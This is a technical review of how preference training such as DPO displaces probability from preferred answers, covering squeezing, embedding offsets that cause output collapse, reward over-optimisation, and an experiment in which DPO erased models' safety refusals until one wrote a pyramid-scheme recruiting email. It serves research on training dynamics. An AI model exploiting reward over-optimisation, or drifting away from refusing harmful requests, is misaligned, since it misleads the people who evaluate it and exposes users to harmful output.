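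Here $G_+$ and $G_-$ contain the gradients with respect to the scores, including DPO's weight for the pair. The matrix $K$ describes how strongly a change in scores in one context carries over to another, and $A_o$ applies the softmax normalisation at the observed position. If only the output layer is trained, $K$ is the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues found that nearly all of these inner products between different completions were positive in Llama-3-8B, so a squeeze in one context tends to cause a squeeze in others.

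Suppose the preferred token is the second one in the example and receives its own upward push. If downward pushes like the one in the first table also arrive from other contexts, with the combined strength of three full pushes, the token's probability ends at 0.093 instead of rising. Thirty pushes would be enough if each carried over at a tenth of its strength. Ren attributes the late fall of preferred completions to this kind of buildup from dispreferred completions elsewhere in the dataset.

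Upward pushes on preferred completions lower the likeliest tokens' scores, and the dataset has as many preferred completions as rejected ones, so the two effects could cancel. The likeliest tokens' scores may still rise overall because less probable tokens have larger gradients, which often makes the downward pushes stronger than the upward ones. This imbalance grows as training separates the two completions. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, but it does so equally for both completions in the pair.

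Ren tested whether probability still concentrates when upward pushes on preferred sequences are paired with downward pushes on dispreferred ones. The test used a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a 16-token vocabulary, fixed random hidden embeddings, and random tokens in both kinds of sequence. Upward pushes alone made the predicted distributions flatter. Upward and downward pushes of equal strength made them more peaked, although the most likely token could change during training. Pairing therefore does not always prevent concentration. However, the test used plain log-likelihood losses with opposite signs and left out DPO's weight, so the downward pushes never faded as they would in DPO.

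### Dispreferred completions from other models

If a person or another model wrote the dispreferred completion, it probably contains tokens to which the model in training assigns low probability. Pushing these tokens down produces the strongest squeezing effect. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which training pushes down the most likely token and the other three all gain probability.

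Averaging over many updates makes the difference clearer. Suppose that dispreferred tokens in a given context follow a distribution $q$. The average change in the score of token $i$ is then

$$s\,(p_i - q_i).$$

If the dispreferred tokens are sampled from the model, $q$ equals $p$ and the average change in each token's score is zero. In the example, the first token's score would fall by 0.2 in 80% of draws and rise by 0.8 in the other 20%. If the dispreferred tokens come from elsewhere, scores rise on average for tokens that are more probable under the model than in the dispreferred data. Real on-policy pairs lie between these cases because annotators select the worse of two samples, so $q$ no longer exactly equals $p$.

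SFT on preferred completions can also create the conditions for squeezing, because long training makes the distribution more peaked and eventually lowers the likelihood of the dispreferred completions. Ren and Sutherland compared DPO runs after zero, one and ten passes of SFT, using the same learning rate. The likelihoods they tracked fell faster after more SFT. This agrees with Rafailov and colleagues, who found displacement only after SFT. However, the result does not distinguish squeezing from their explanation, which is that a reference model's own samples must become less likely on average.

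### Tracking answers that were not in the pairs

Most experiments on displacement measure the likelihood of only the two completions in each pair. Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of answer to the same prompts. They took 5,000 training examples each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and used 500 of the training prompts as a probe set. For each prompt, they prepared up to 14 answers, then averaged the log-likelihood of each kind of answer over the set.

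The answers included two ChatGPT rewrites of each completion, one that kept the meaning but changed the wording and one that kept the form but changed the meaning. They also included answers to other questions, an unrelated English sentence and the preferred completion with its words shuffled. The researchers used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They report DPO curves for three of the Pythia models and the smaller Qwen model, and all four show similar trends.

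| Answer | Change in log-likelihood during DPO |
|---|---|
| Preferred completion | Fell, in some runs after an initial rise |
| Rewrites of the preferred completion | Fell faster than the preferred completion |
| Dispreferred completion | Fell fastest |
| Rewrites of the dispreferred completion | Fell more slowly than the dispreferred completion, but faster than rewrites of the preferred one |
| Likeliest token at each position | Rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes |

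The first four rows are in the order one would expect if each push spreads to similar text. Rewrites of the preferred completion receive its upward push only indirectly, so their likelihood falls faster than that of the preferred completion itself. But similarity to the dispreferred completion cannot easily explain why the likelihood of almost everything else also fell. Shuffled words resemble neither completion, and their likelihood fell much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate.

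The drop in the rewrites' likelihood also matters for output quality, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning should be about as good an answer as the original. If displacement in these models had moved probability to other wordings of the preferred answer, at least some of these rewrites should have become more likely. Two rewrites per completion are a tiny sample of the possible wordings, though, so others may have become more likely.

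For the last row, the researchers added up the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred completion, given the completion's preceding tokens, whether or not that token was the one in the completion. This sum rose by 50. By comparison, the log-probability of the preferred completions rose by 40 during SFT, from −130 to −90. If the completions were 100 tokens long, a rise of 50 would increase the typical probability of the most likely token from 0.32 to 0.53.

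Ren later repeated the measurement along a sequence of random words and found a similar rise, so the distributions became more concentrated even in contexts unlike the preferred completion. He also stresses that the tokens in the last row do not form an answer the model would write. The model predicts each one from the preceding text of the preferred completion rather than from the earlier top tokens, so together they may not even be grammatical.

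Ren and Sutherland conclude that they have found the missing probability. The evidence supports this for single tokens, but it does not show that one complete answer gained the probability, since even a sequence with a log-likelihood of −63 has a probability of only about $4 \times 10^{-28}$. The measure also picks the top token afresh at each checkpoint, so it would rise just as much if a formerly unlikely token became the most likely one, which is not what the squeezing effect predicts. For instance, a shared shift in the hidden embeddings can raise the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

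Another comparison tests the role of unlikely dispreferred completions more directly. SFT on Qwen1.5-1.8B included both the preferred and dispreferred completions, so the dispreferred ones started DPO with a high likelihood. The top-token measure dropped at first, then rose more slowly than in the ordinary run.

### Repetitive answers

The most likely token at each step does not always lead to a good answer. It reflects the model's probabilities from before preference training, including any flaws in them. As more probability moves to that token, random sampling becomes more like always choosing the top token, and the model is less likely to recover from a poor continuation. It can then get stuck repeating itself, because a phrase often becomes more likely once it has appeared in the answer.

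Ren and Sutherland show DPO-trained models falling into such loops. One model repeatedly thanks the user, and another asks a long series of nearly identical questions. They suggest squeezing as a cause, but they don't report a repetition rate that could be compared with the concentration of probability. They excluded degenerate answers when comparing models on 1,000 test prompts, and this reduced the number of comparisons only slightly. Severe loops were therefore uncommon in those models, and repetition probably doesn't explain most of DPO's effect on win rate.

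### Assumptions and competing evidence

The proof of the squeezing effect covers one softmax prediction with fixed hidden embeddings. To extend it to language models, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during training. They computed this influence directly for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Doing the same for language models would have taken too much compute, so they tracked a lower bound, which was fairly stable. Their analysis treats $K$ mainly as a measure of strength, although it is a matrix and can also change the direction of a push. Ren lists this among the limitations, along with the gap between a model's confidence in an answer and its ability.

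Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments show displacement that squeezing cannot explain. The preferred and dispreferred tokens followed the same context, so their pushes on the other tokens' scores should have cancelled. In several settings the preferred token was also the most likely one, yet it lost probability instead of gaining it. Razin and colleagues attribute this to movement of the hidden embedding, which the proof of the squeezing effect holds fixed. Ren says that they also object that a one-step analysis of squeezing is insufficient, and he responds with his argument about accumulation across contexts. Both mechanisms can operate in the same training run, and neither set of experiments measures how much each contributes.

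Squeezing could explain the late fall in entropy in Shi and colleagues' DPO and IPO runs, but not the earlier rise. It also cannot explain their hinge runs on UltraFeedback, in which probability spread out instead of concentrating. Preference losses that lower the probability of dispreferred completions therefore do not always make the distribution more peaked.

In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, then makes the correct ones more likely and the rest less likely. The model generates these answers itself, so squeezing should be weaker than with off-policy pairs, but an incorrect answer can still contain unlikely tokens. Huo and colleagues argue that the resulting concentration of probability stops models from finding new solutions.

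Researchers measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts, which should fall if its answers become too alike. After training on 3,000 questions, the share fell on four of five tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but rose on all five for one with 7 billion. Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the result by 3.3 percentage points.

The more direct evidence for squeezing is weak. On one test, the average log-likelihood of the model's answers when it always picks the top token rose only from −124.3 to −122.4. On another, three training methods have the same value to seven decimal places, which suggests an error. In the proof of squeezing, only the penalised token's score falls, which would raise all the other probabilities by the same factor. The reported concentration of probability may be real, but these results do not establish that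 squeezing causes it.

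## Why separating the pairs better can go with worse output

A preference loss scores only fixed pairs, so it does not directly limit the probability of completions outside the dataset. Training can therefore separate the pairs better and still make the model's answers worse.

Zhang and Ranganath describe such a case, and the table adds invented numbers to it. A prompt has only three possible answers, one good, one fair and one bad. The dataset contains the good and fair answers, with the good one marked as preferred, but not the bad one.

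| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Fair | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| Bad | 0.01 | 0.949 |

After training, the good answer is 50 times as probable as the fair one, up from 1.25 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, this change lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.526. But if a judge prefers the good answer to the fair one 60% of the time, and either of them to the bad one 98 or 99% of the time, the trained model wins only 5% of comparisons with the original.

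*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar effect in a small experiment. The researchers took a recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step, applied SFT on the preferred sequence from a single pair of action sequences, and then trained it on the pair. Under DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, the sequences in the pair became less probable, and some sequences outside it gained a substantial share of the probability.

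The mismatch can persist even with fresh data. Zhang and Ranganath consider a version of DPO that draws new answers at every step and uses the judge's exact preferences. In their example, the judge prefers the best of three answers to the second 90% of the time and the second to the worst 60% of the time. The starting model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A model that changes these to 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 has a DPO loss of 0.59, while one that changes them to 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.64. Yet the lower-loss model wins 69% of comparisons with the starting model, while the other wins just over 70%. The lower-loss model has also moved slightly further from the starting model, so the KL penalty in the RLHF objective does not explain the difference.

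### Objectives that target win rate

Zhang and Ranganath classify training methods by whether they optimise win rate directly. RLHF optimises a modified form of win rate. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that the first beats the second, so a higher average reward means higher average log-odds against any fixed competitor. Nash learning from human feedback also trains the competitor, so each model is trained to beat the other.

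Without a KL penalty, improving such an objective always improves its form of win rate. With the penalty, an improvement means a higher win rate, a smaller distance from the reference model, or both. DPO has only the weaker guarantee that its ideal solution is the same as RLHF's.

SFT on preferred completions lacks even this guarantee. Let $\bar p(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ beats a random answer from the original model. If both answers in each pair come from that model, and SFT reproduces the distribution of preferred answers exactly, the new model's win rate against the original is

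$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_y\big[\bar p(y)\big].$$

Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and the judge always prefers one of them. The better answer then has $\bar p = 0.75$ and the worse one 0.25, so the variance is 0.0625. SFT reaches a win rate of 62.5%, while a model that always gave the better answer would reach 75%. Some pairs contain two copies of the worse answer, so it is sometimes the preferred completion, and SFT trains the model to produce it. Even a perfect fit to the preferred completions can therefore fall well short of the best win rate.

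In practice, RLHF did not achieve its theoretical advantage. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B on two dialogue datasets and measured win rate with the same judge that had labelled the data. RLHF models beat the starting model in 55 to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the KL penalty, much less than the ideal solution would achieve. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge did not help.

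Zhang and Ranganath also varied the form of win rate, the strength of the penalty and how preferences were estimated, for 72 combinations in all. None of these choices was significantly related to win rate, but a lower training loss was associated with a higher win rate. They therefore attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimisation. For DPO, where the loss predicts win rate less reliably, they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

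### Over-optimisation as the KL divergence grows

Over-optimisation was already known from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models against a learned reward model and used a separate "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Too much optimisation of the learned reward could lower the gold-standard score.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar decline. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For each loss, win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew.

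When the penalty was weak, most 6.9B runs performed best about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. The 1B models moved furthest from the reference model and over-optimised almost at once. IPO kept models closer to the reference model than the other losses did, and the 6.9B model trained with it showed little or no decline.

To describe the curves, the researchers borrowed a formula from Gao and colleagues. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, it predicts a score of

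$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak more clearly than they support this particular formula.

The researchers then replaced the KL divergence with a measure of how far the log-likelihood of held-out preferred summaries had fallen relative to the reference model. Win rate again rose and then fell, much as it did in Shi and colleagues' 7B and 35B models. The researchers conclude that falling likelihoods need not be harmful and are even necessary for improvement. The plots support the first claim better than the second, because the likelihood, the KL divergence and the amount of learning all changed together.

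Longer answers do not fully explain the decline, since DPO with a length correction also over-optimised, perhaps more severely. Length did, however, explain more of the variation in the log-probability ratio between the trained and reference models at 1B parameters than at the two larger sizes. The researchers take this as a sign that models with limited capacity rely on simpler features.

Better separation of the pairs did not predict win rate either. For DPO and the hinge loss, win rate had little or no correlation with the share of pairs a model classified correctly relative to the reference. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

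### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use a stricter measure called ranking accuracy. It counts a pair as correct only if the model gives the preferred completion at least as high a probability as the dispreferred one. It does not compare these probabilities with the reference model's, so a model can improve the margin on every pair without ranking any more of them correctly.

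Most of the public preference-tuned models tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. DPO hardly changed the accuracy of some of them. On AlpacaFarm, for example, Zephyr-7B ranked 54.5% of pairs correctly after SFT and 54.3% after DPO when log-likelihoods were averaged per token. With summed log-likelihoods, both figures were near 42%, partly because preferred completions tend to be longer.

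A perfectly trained model would do far better. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y^+$, the ideal solution of DPO or RLHF satisfies

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\Delta^*$ is that solution's margin relative to the reference model. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $10 \log 3$, or almost 11, so the ideal solution ranks a pair correctly even if the reference model favours the dispreferred completion by 10 in log-likelihood. Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's repeated human ratings to compare four tuned models with this ideal and found gaps of 19 to 59 percentage points.

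Real training stops long before it reaches the ideal. If the reference model favours the dispreferred completion by $c$, the margin must reach $c$ before the model ranks the pair correctly, which means the DPO loss on the pair must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the earlier example with reference log-likelihoods of −120 and −100, $c$ is 20, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss must fall to 0.127. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

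Researchers tracked ranking accuracy and win rate through one pass of training. To measure win rate, they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 500 training prompts with those of the reference model. At first both measures rose together. Once the parameters had moved far enough from their starting point, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this fall, because the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

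In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by nine factors from 0 to 2. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction at factors of 1.25 and above, where the reference model has more influence than in ordinary DPO. They suspect that moving far from the reference model damages the general writing ability learned in pretraining. They did not test this directly, and their win-rate results come from one model and one dataset.

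### A shift shared by both completions

Li and colleagues identified a change inside the model that can ruin its output while leaving the pairs well separated. Their main experiment used 5,383 lists of driving decisions, each with four responses ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. They trained Llama-2-7B with a loss that compares the average log-likelihood per token of the responses in a list and has no reference model. For a pair, this per-token ranking loss is

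$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s^+ - s^-)\big),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two averages. SimPO uses the same formula with an added target margin.

After three passes over the training data, the model gave the best response the highest score in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists of responses. When asked to write, however, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every answer. The same kind of training caused some form of collapse in 14 of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, although several collapsed only after three or six times as much training.

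To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared the final hidden embeddings of the trained and base models while both read the same dispreferred responses. They split the change at each position $t$ into two parts:

$$h_t - h_t^{\text{base}} = \bar b + r_t$$

The vector $\bar b$, called the common-mode offset, is the average change over positions and responses. The residual $r_t$ is the rest of the change at position $t$. The offset adds the same amount, $\langle w_v, \bar b\rangle$, to the score of token $v$ at every position. Offsets computed from preferred and from dispreferred responses pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.996.

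Such an offset can ruin the model's output without changing the margin. In an invented example, the correct next token at some position is the most likely, with probability 0.5. A rare token has a score 20 lower, and the offset raises that score relative to all others.

| Gain of the rare token | Its probability | Fall in the correct token's log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
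| 20 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 0.9999 | 9.3 |

If the same happens at every position of both completions, a gain of 30 lowers the log-likelihood of each by 9.3 per token. The difference between the two log-likelihoods stays the same, and so does any loss that depends only on this difference. But the model now writes the rare token almost every time.

Measurements on real models roughly matched this description. Li and colleagues added the trained offset to the base model's hidden embeddings in four runs that had collapsed. The offset lowered the average log-likelihood of both preferred and dispreferred responses by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 in a typical list.

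These figures explain why the loss does little to stop the offset, but not why the offset grows. It can grow without preference pairs, since SFT on preferred responses alone also produced a shared offset. That offset was about 60% as long as the one in the main experiment and raised no token's score by more than 3.4, so no token dominated the output. Preference training seems to determine mainly how far the offset grows and which tokens' scores it raises most.

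The offset also differs from the squeezing effect, in which the most likely tokens gain probability. Many of the tokens that took over had started with scores 17 to 39 below the base model's top token. They were often rare tokens with unusually long unembeddings, which gain more from a given offset. On UltraFeedback, however, the token that took over was the ordinary word fragment "Conf".

### Adding and removing the offset

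An offset that appears in collapsed models could be a symptom of the collapse, so Li and colleagues changed the offset directly to test whether it causes the collapse.

Adding the offset to the hidden embeddings of an untrained base model made the token the top prediction on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. Removing the part of the offset along that token's unembedding made the model collapse onto a different token, so the damage did not depend on one particular word. Adding only the residual changes rarely made the original token the top prediction.

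They also subtracted the offset's effect from the scores of the collapsed Llama-2 model while it wrote answers to 60 held-out prompts.

| Effect removed | Degenerate answers | Log-likelihood per token, preferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −13.37 |
| On the repeated token only | 22% | −8.73 |
| On the eight most favoured tokens | 65% | −7.17 |
| Half of the effect on all tokens | 0% | −4.70 |
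| The whole effect on all tokens | 7% | −5.34 |

Removing half the effect ended the collapse and restored much of the preferred completions' likelihood. The model then wrote normal text, but although it had learned to rank the driving decisions, it still did not produce one in the required format.

Li and colleagues also tried an intervention during training, which they call centring. They subtracted the current offset from the hidden embeddings when computing the loss for dispreferred responses, so that a larger offset could no longer lower those responses' scores. With centring, Llama-2 no longer collapsed on the driving data, although the offset remained almost as large as before.

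Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse in the models examined. The researchers also used two earlier runs, in which all parameters were trainable, to predict that a new run would collapse between steps 200 and 300. It collapsed at step 250, which adds some support.

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse on either dataset. With a penalty on the overall size of the scores, about 65% of the displaced probability still went to a single token, compared with 74% without it. After nine passes over the driving data, models trained with an NLL term still put 71% of the displaced probability on one token when evaluated on dispreferred responses, but only 2% of the answers they generated were degenerate. In these models, the token can become dominant after the end of the answer, where the NLL term has no effect.

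Centring worked more reliably with an NLL term and a direct penalty on the offset's length, on its effect on token scores, or on both. In four base models, no rare token came to dominate within nine passes, and accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 0.94 and 0.96. With 18 passes, however, the two OLMo models moved probability to unsuitable tokens in other ways.

Preventing collapse also did not guarantee good answers. On UltraFeedback, Llama-2 with centring alone won only 20% of comparisons with its base model. The full method with a strong NLL term won 65%, but the NLL term by itself won 64%. Each win rate comes from 300 prompts and has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the one-point difference is no evidence that controlling the offset improved the answers.

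### How far different losses keep pushing

A token can take over only if the offset raises its score enough to overtake the base model's top choice. Li and colleagues call the ratio of this gain to the original gap the dose. In the invented example, the dose is 1 when the gain reaches 20. In 510 checkpoints from ten models that later collapsed, they found that no token dominated most positions while the median dose was below 1. A higher dose did not always cause collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75 for the ordinary token "e", and the model still wrote fluently.

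The dose depends partly on how long the loss keeps pushing a pair apart. When the margin multiplied by $\beta$ reaches 5, a pair's weight in a logistic loss is $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$, about 1% of its value at zero margin. Li and colleagues treat this as the point where the loss stops pushing, and call the corresponding margin per token the loss's demand:

$$\text{demand} = \frac{5}{\beta} \ \text{ for averaged log-likelihoods}, \qquad \frac{5}{\beta\,|y|} \ \text{ for summed ones.}$$

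For the per-token loss with $\beta = 0.12$, the required gap is about 42. The median gap to "Conf" on UltraFeedback was only 17.5, so the loss was still separating the pairs long after the offset could have closed that gap. DPO sums over the whole completion, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average length of 182 tokens, it requires a gap of only about 0.3 per token. SimPO falls in between, at 2.4 or 3.0 including its target margin.

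The next table compares the losses on UltraFeedback. Where two values appear, they are for three and nine passes through the data. Pair accuracy is measured on held-out pairs, and win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Loss and starting model | Demand | Dose | Degenerate answers | Pair accuracy | Win rate |
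|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss, Llama-2-7B | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 0.68 | 25% |
| Same, with reference model | 42 | 1.91 → 4.53 | 99% → 99% | 0.68 → 0.71 | 26% → 17% |
| SimPO with adapters, Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 0.29 → 0.53 | 0.7% → 28% | 0.67 → 0.73 | 7% → 6% |
| SimPO on all parameters, Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 0.33 → 1.29 | 0.7% → 80% | 0.70 → 0.76 | 10% → 7% |
| SimPO on all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 0.52 → 1.30 | 30% → 86% | 0.78 → 0.79 | 13% → 3% |
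| SimPO on all parameters, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 1.3% → 0% | 0.67 → 0.75 | 63% → 34% |
| DPO with adapters, Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 0.08 → 0.12 | 3% → 1% | 0.63 → 0.64 | 68% → 66% |

Adapters are small sets of added parameters that developers train instead of the full model. Training all parameters of Llama-2-7B with DPO also gave a win rate of 66%. Ordinary DPO therefore avoided collapse and improved on its base model, whereas SimPO had a win rate of only 3 to 13% when training started from a base model.

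Low demand is a plausible reason why DPO did not collapse, but it cannot explain all the differences in quality. After three passes, SimPO with adapters had almost no degenerate answers by the usual measures, yet it won fewer comparisons than the per-token model that repeated one token. SimPO's answers contained strings of unrelated words, which tests for repetition do not detect. Adding the SimPO offset to the base model did not reproduce this damage. The per-token loss also produced such strings at $\beta = 10$, where the demand is only 0.5, close to DPO's.

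The offset also does not explain ordinary likelihood displacement under DPO. Adding only the offset from a DPO run to the base model lowered average log-likelihoods by 0.005 per token for preferred completions and 0.013 per token for dispreferred ones. Over 182 tokens, these drops total about 1 and 2 respectively, far less than the drops of tens of units in other DPO experiments.

### Pair accuracy against the judges' preferences

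Li and colleagues made 17 runs with Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, and the runs with higher pair accuracy tended to have lower win rates. The rank correlation between the two was −0.78 using Skywork-Reward-V2 to measure win rate and −0.79 using ArmoRM, the other public reward model.

Much of this correlation comes from the gap between two groups of runs. Three DPO runs and three with an NLL term had accuracies of 0.63 to 0.66 and won 52 to 68% of comparisons judged by Skywork. The other 11 had accuracies of 0.67 to 0.76 and won at most 26%. Within these 11, the rank correlations calculated from the published figures are only about −0.3 for Skywork and −0.2 for ArmoRM. The runs differed in their losses and penalties, so the overall correlation does not show that better ranking itself made the answers worse.

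Comparing shorter and longer training with the same loss avoids part of this problem. In all six of these comparisons in the table, longer training came with higher accuracy and a lower win rate as judged by Skywork, though three of the drops in win rate were small enough to be noise. The win rate as judged by ArmoRM fell in five of the comparisons and rose by one point in the sixth.

The base models also limit what the win rates can show. Llama-2 without instruction tuning often fails to answer the question, so beating it shows little, and Li and colleagues use these win rates only to compare runs. Both judges are reward models, which may score badly damaged text unreliably. For example, the per-token run on all parameters had a win rate of 24% under one judge and 45% under the other. Li and colleagues ran most settings with one random seed, although the main collapse on each dataset recurred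 with two more.

The SimPO run that started after SFT is closer to normal practice. Between three and nine passes, its win rate against the SFT model roughly halved with both judges, falling from 65% to 33% with ArmoRM. None of its final answers met the usual criteria for degeneration, and no single token came close to dominating. But the answers became far less probable under the SFT model, with their average negative log-likelihood per token rising from 1.35 to 3.86. The longer run would have looked better on both pair accuracy and a check for repetition.

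## When displacement does harm and when it does not

Displacement is most likely to be harmless when a prompt has many good answers, because the probability that the preferred answer loses can go to others that are just as good. Suppose a user asks for a thank-you note, and the model gives each of 1,000 good notes a probability of 0.0008 and all poor notes together a probability of 0.2. Training makes the preferred note 100 times less probable, but it also halves the total probability of the poor notes. The preferred note's log-likelihood has fallen by 4.6, but the model now writes a good note 90% of the time, up from 80%.

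The same fall does serious harm when only one answer is correct, because any probability the correct label loses goes to wrong answers. If the correct label's probability fell from 0.8 to 0.008, the model would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

Most requests to a chat model are more like the thank-you note. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there and needs no remedy. The over-optimisation experiments on TL;DR summaries are consistent with this, as win rates at first rose while the preferred summaries became less likely. But win rates can rise overall even if displacement does some harm. Yang and colleagues' models, for example, showed less displacement than ordinary DPO models and won more comparisons with them.

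### Training models to refuse unsafe requests

The clearest case of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make models refuse unsafe requests. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, instruction-tuned models that already refused most such requests. They trained on about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled two answers from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. Training lasted one pass over the data, or about 12 updates.

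The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Safety training often involves a trade-off with helpfulness, but these runs did not try to keep the models helpful, so that trade-off does not explain the drop.

The likely cause is that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In one example, a user wanted an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two answers both declined in a sentence and offered other help, with slightly different wording. A pair like this contains no information about whether to refuse, and DPO can widen the margin only through the small differences between the two refusals. After training, Llama wrote the email. Similarly, in the one-token experiment, learning to prefer No to Never made Yes more likely.

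Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases, the preferred completions lost likelihood and refusal rates dropped. The result for the non-refusal pairs complicates the comparison with No and Never. The preferred completions in those pairs were unsafe answers, so refusals should have become more common if probability had simply moved to the opposite kind of answer. Some of the probability presumably went to other unsafe answers instead.

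### Four versions of the refusal training

The researchers compared the original training with three alternatives. The first added an SFT term to the loss. The second used "gold" pairs, each containing a human-labelled refusal and non-refusal from a range of other models. The third kept only the 5% of original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which are the pairs whose two completions have the least similar representations in the model. The table shows the average change in the preferred completions' log-likelihood over three runs.

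| Training | Effect on refusal rate | Preferred log-likelihood, Gemma | Preferred log-likelihood, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Large drop | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| Original pairs with SFT term | No drop | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Gold pairs | No drop | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| Filtered pairs | Larger rise than with the SFT term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The SFT term reversed the fall in likelihood, whereas filtering only reduced it. Yet the models refused more often after training on the filtered pairs than with the SFT term. The preferred refusals lost a great deal of likelihood while refusals as a whole became more common, so the probability must have gone largely to other refusals. This is strong evidence that displacement can be harmless. The comparison was not biased against the SFT term, because the researchers had chosen the weight that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. Repeating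 the experiment with IPO produced the same pattern of likelihoods, and filtering again reduced the problem.

The filtered pairs probably worked because they more often contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Such pairs tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs with two answers of the same type. The judge's labels in this dataset would also have allowed a simpler filter that drops every same-type pair, but none of the four conditions tested one, so it is unclear how much the CHES score adds when such labels exist.

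The amount of training also differed. Five per cent of the training set is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so a single pass over them is at most one update. Less training could explain why the refusal rate did not drop, but not why it rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when more were kept, the refusal rate dropped again. The gold runs used a learning rate five times lower than the others, which may also have protected them.

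None of these figures measures how the models treated harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Filtering also discards most of the data, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that the discarded pairs may still contain useful comparisons.

### DPO on mathematics and science questions

Mathematics problems usually have one correct final answer, which makes displacement riskier. A solution is also a chain of steps, and small drops in accuracy at each step add up. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.98, it completes the solution correctly 82% of the time. At 0.95 per step, this falls to 60%.

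Wrong solutions can make this worse. *MDPO* (2025) points out that a model usually gets the first steps of a wrong solution right, and that DPO may lower the probability of those steps along with the error. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that when one solution is certainly right and the other certainly wrong, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The ideal DPO policy then gives the wrong solution a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is. Pushing a solution that far down may also damage correct solutions that share many of its tokens.

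In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured both accuracy and likelihood. They used Llama-2-70B-Chat and three sets of questions: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (harder competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). For each training problem, they sampled 20 or 30 solutions from the model, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. The table shows percentage accuracy after one round of training.

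| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
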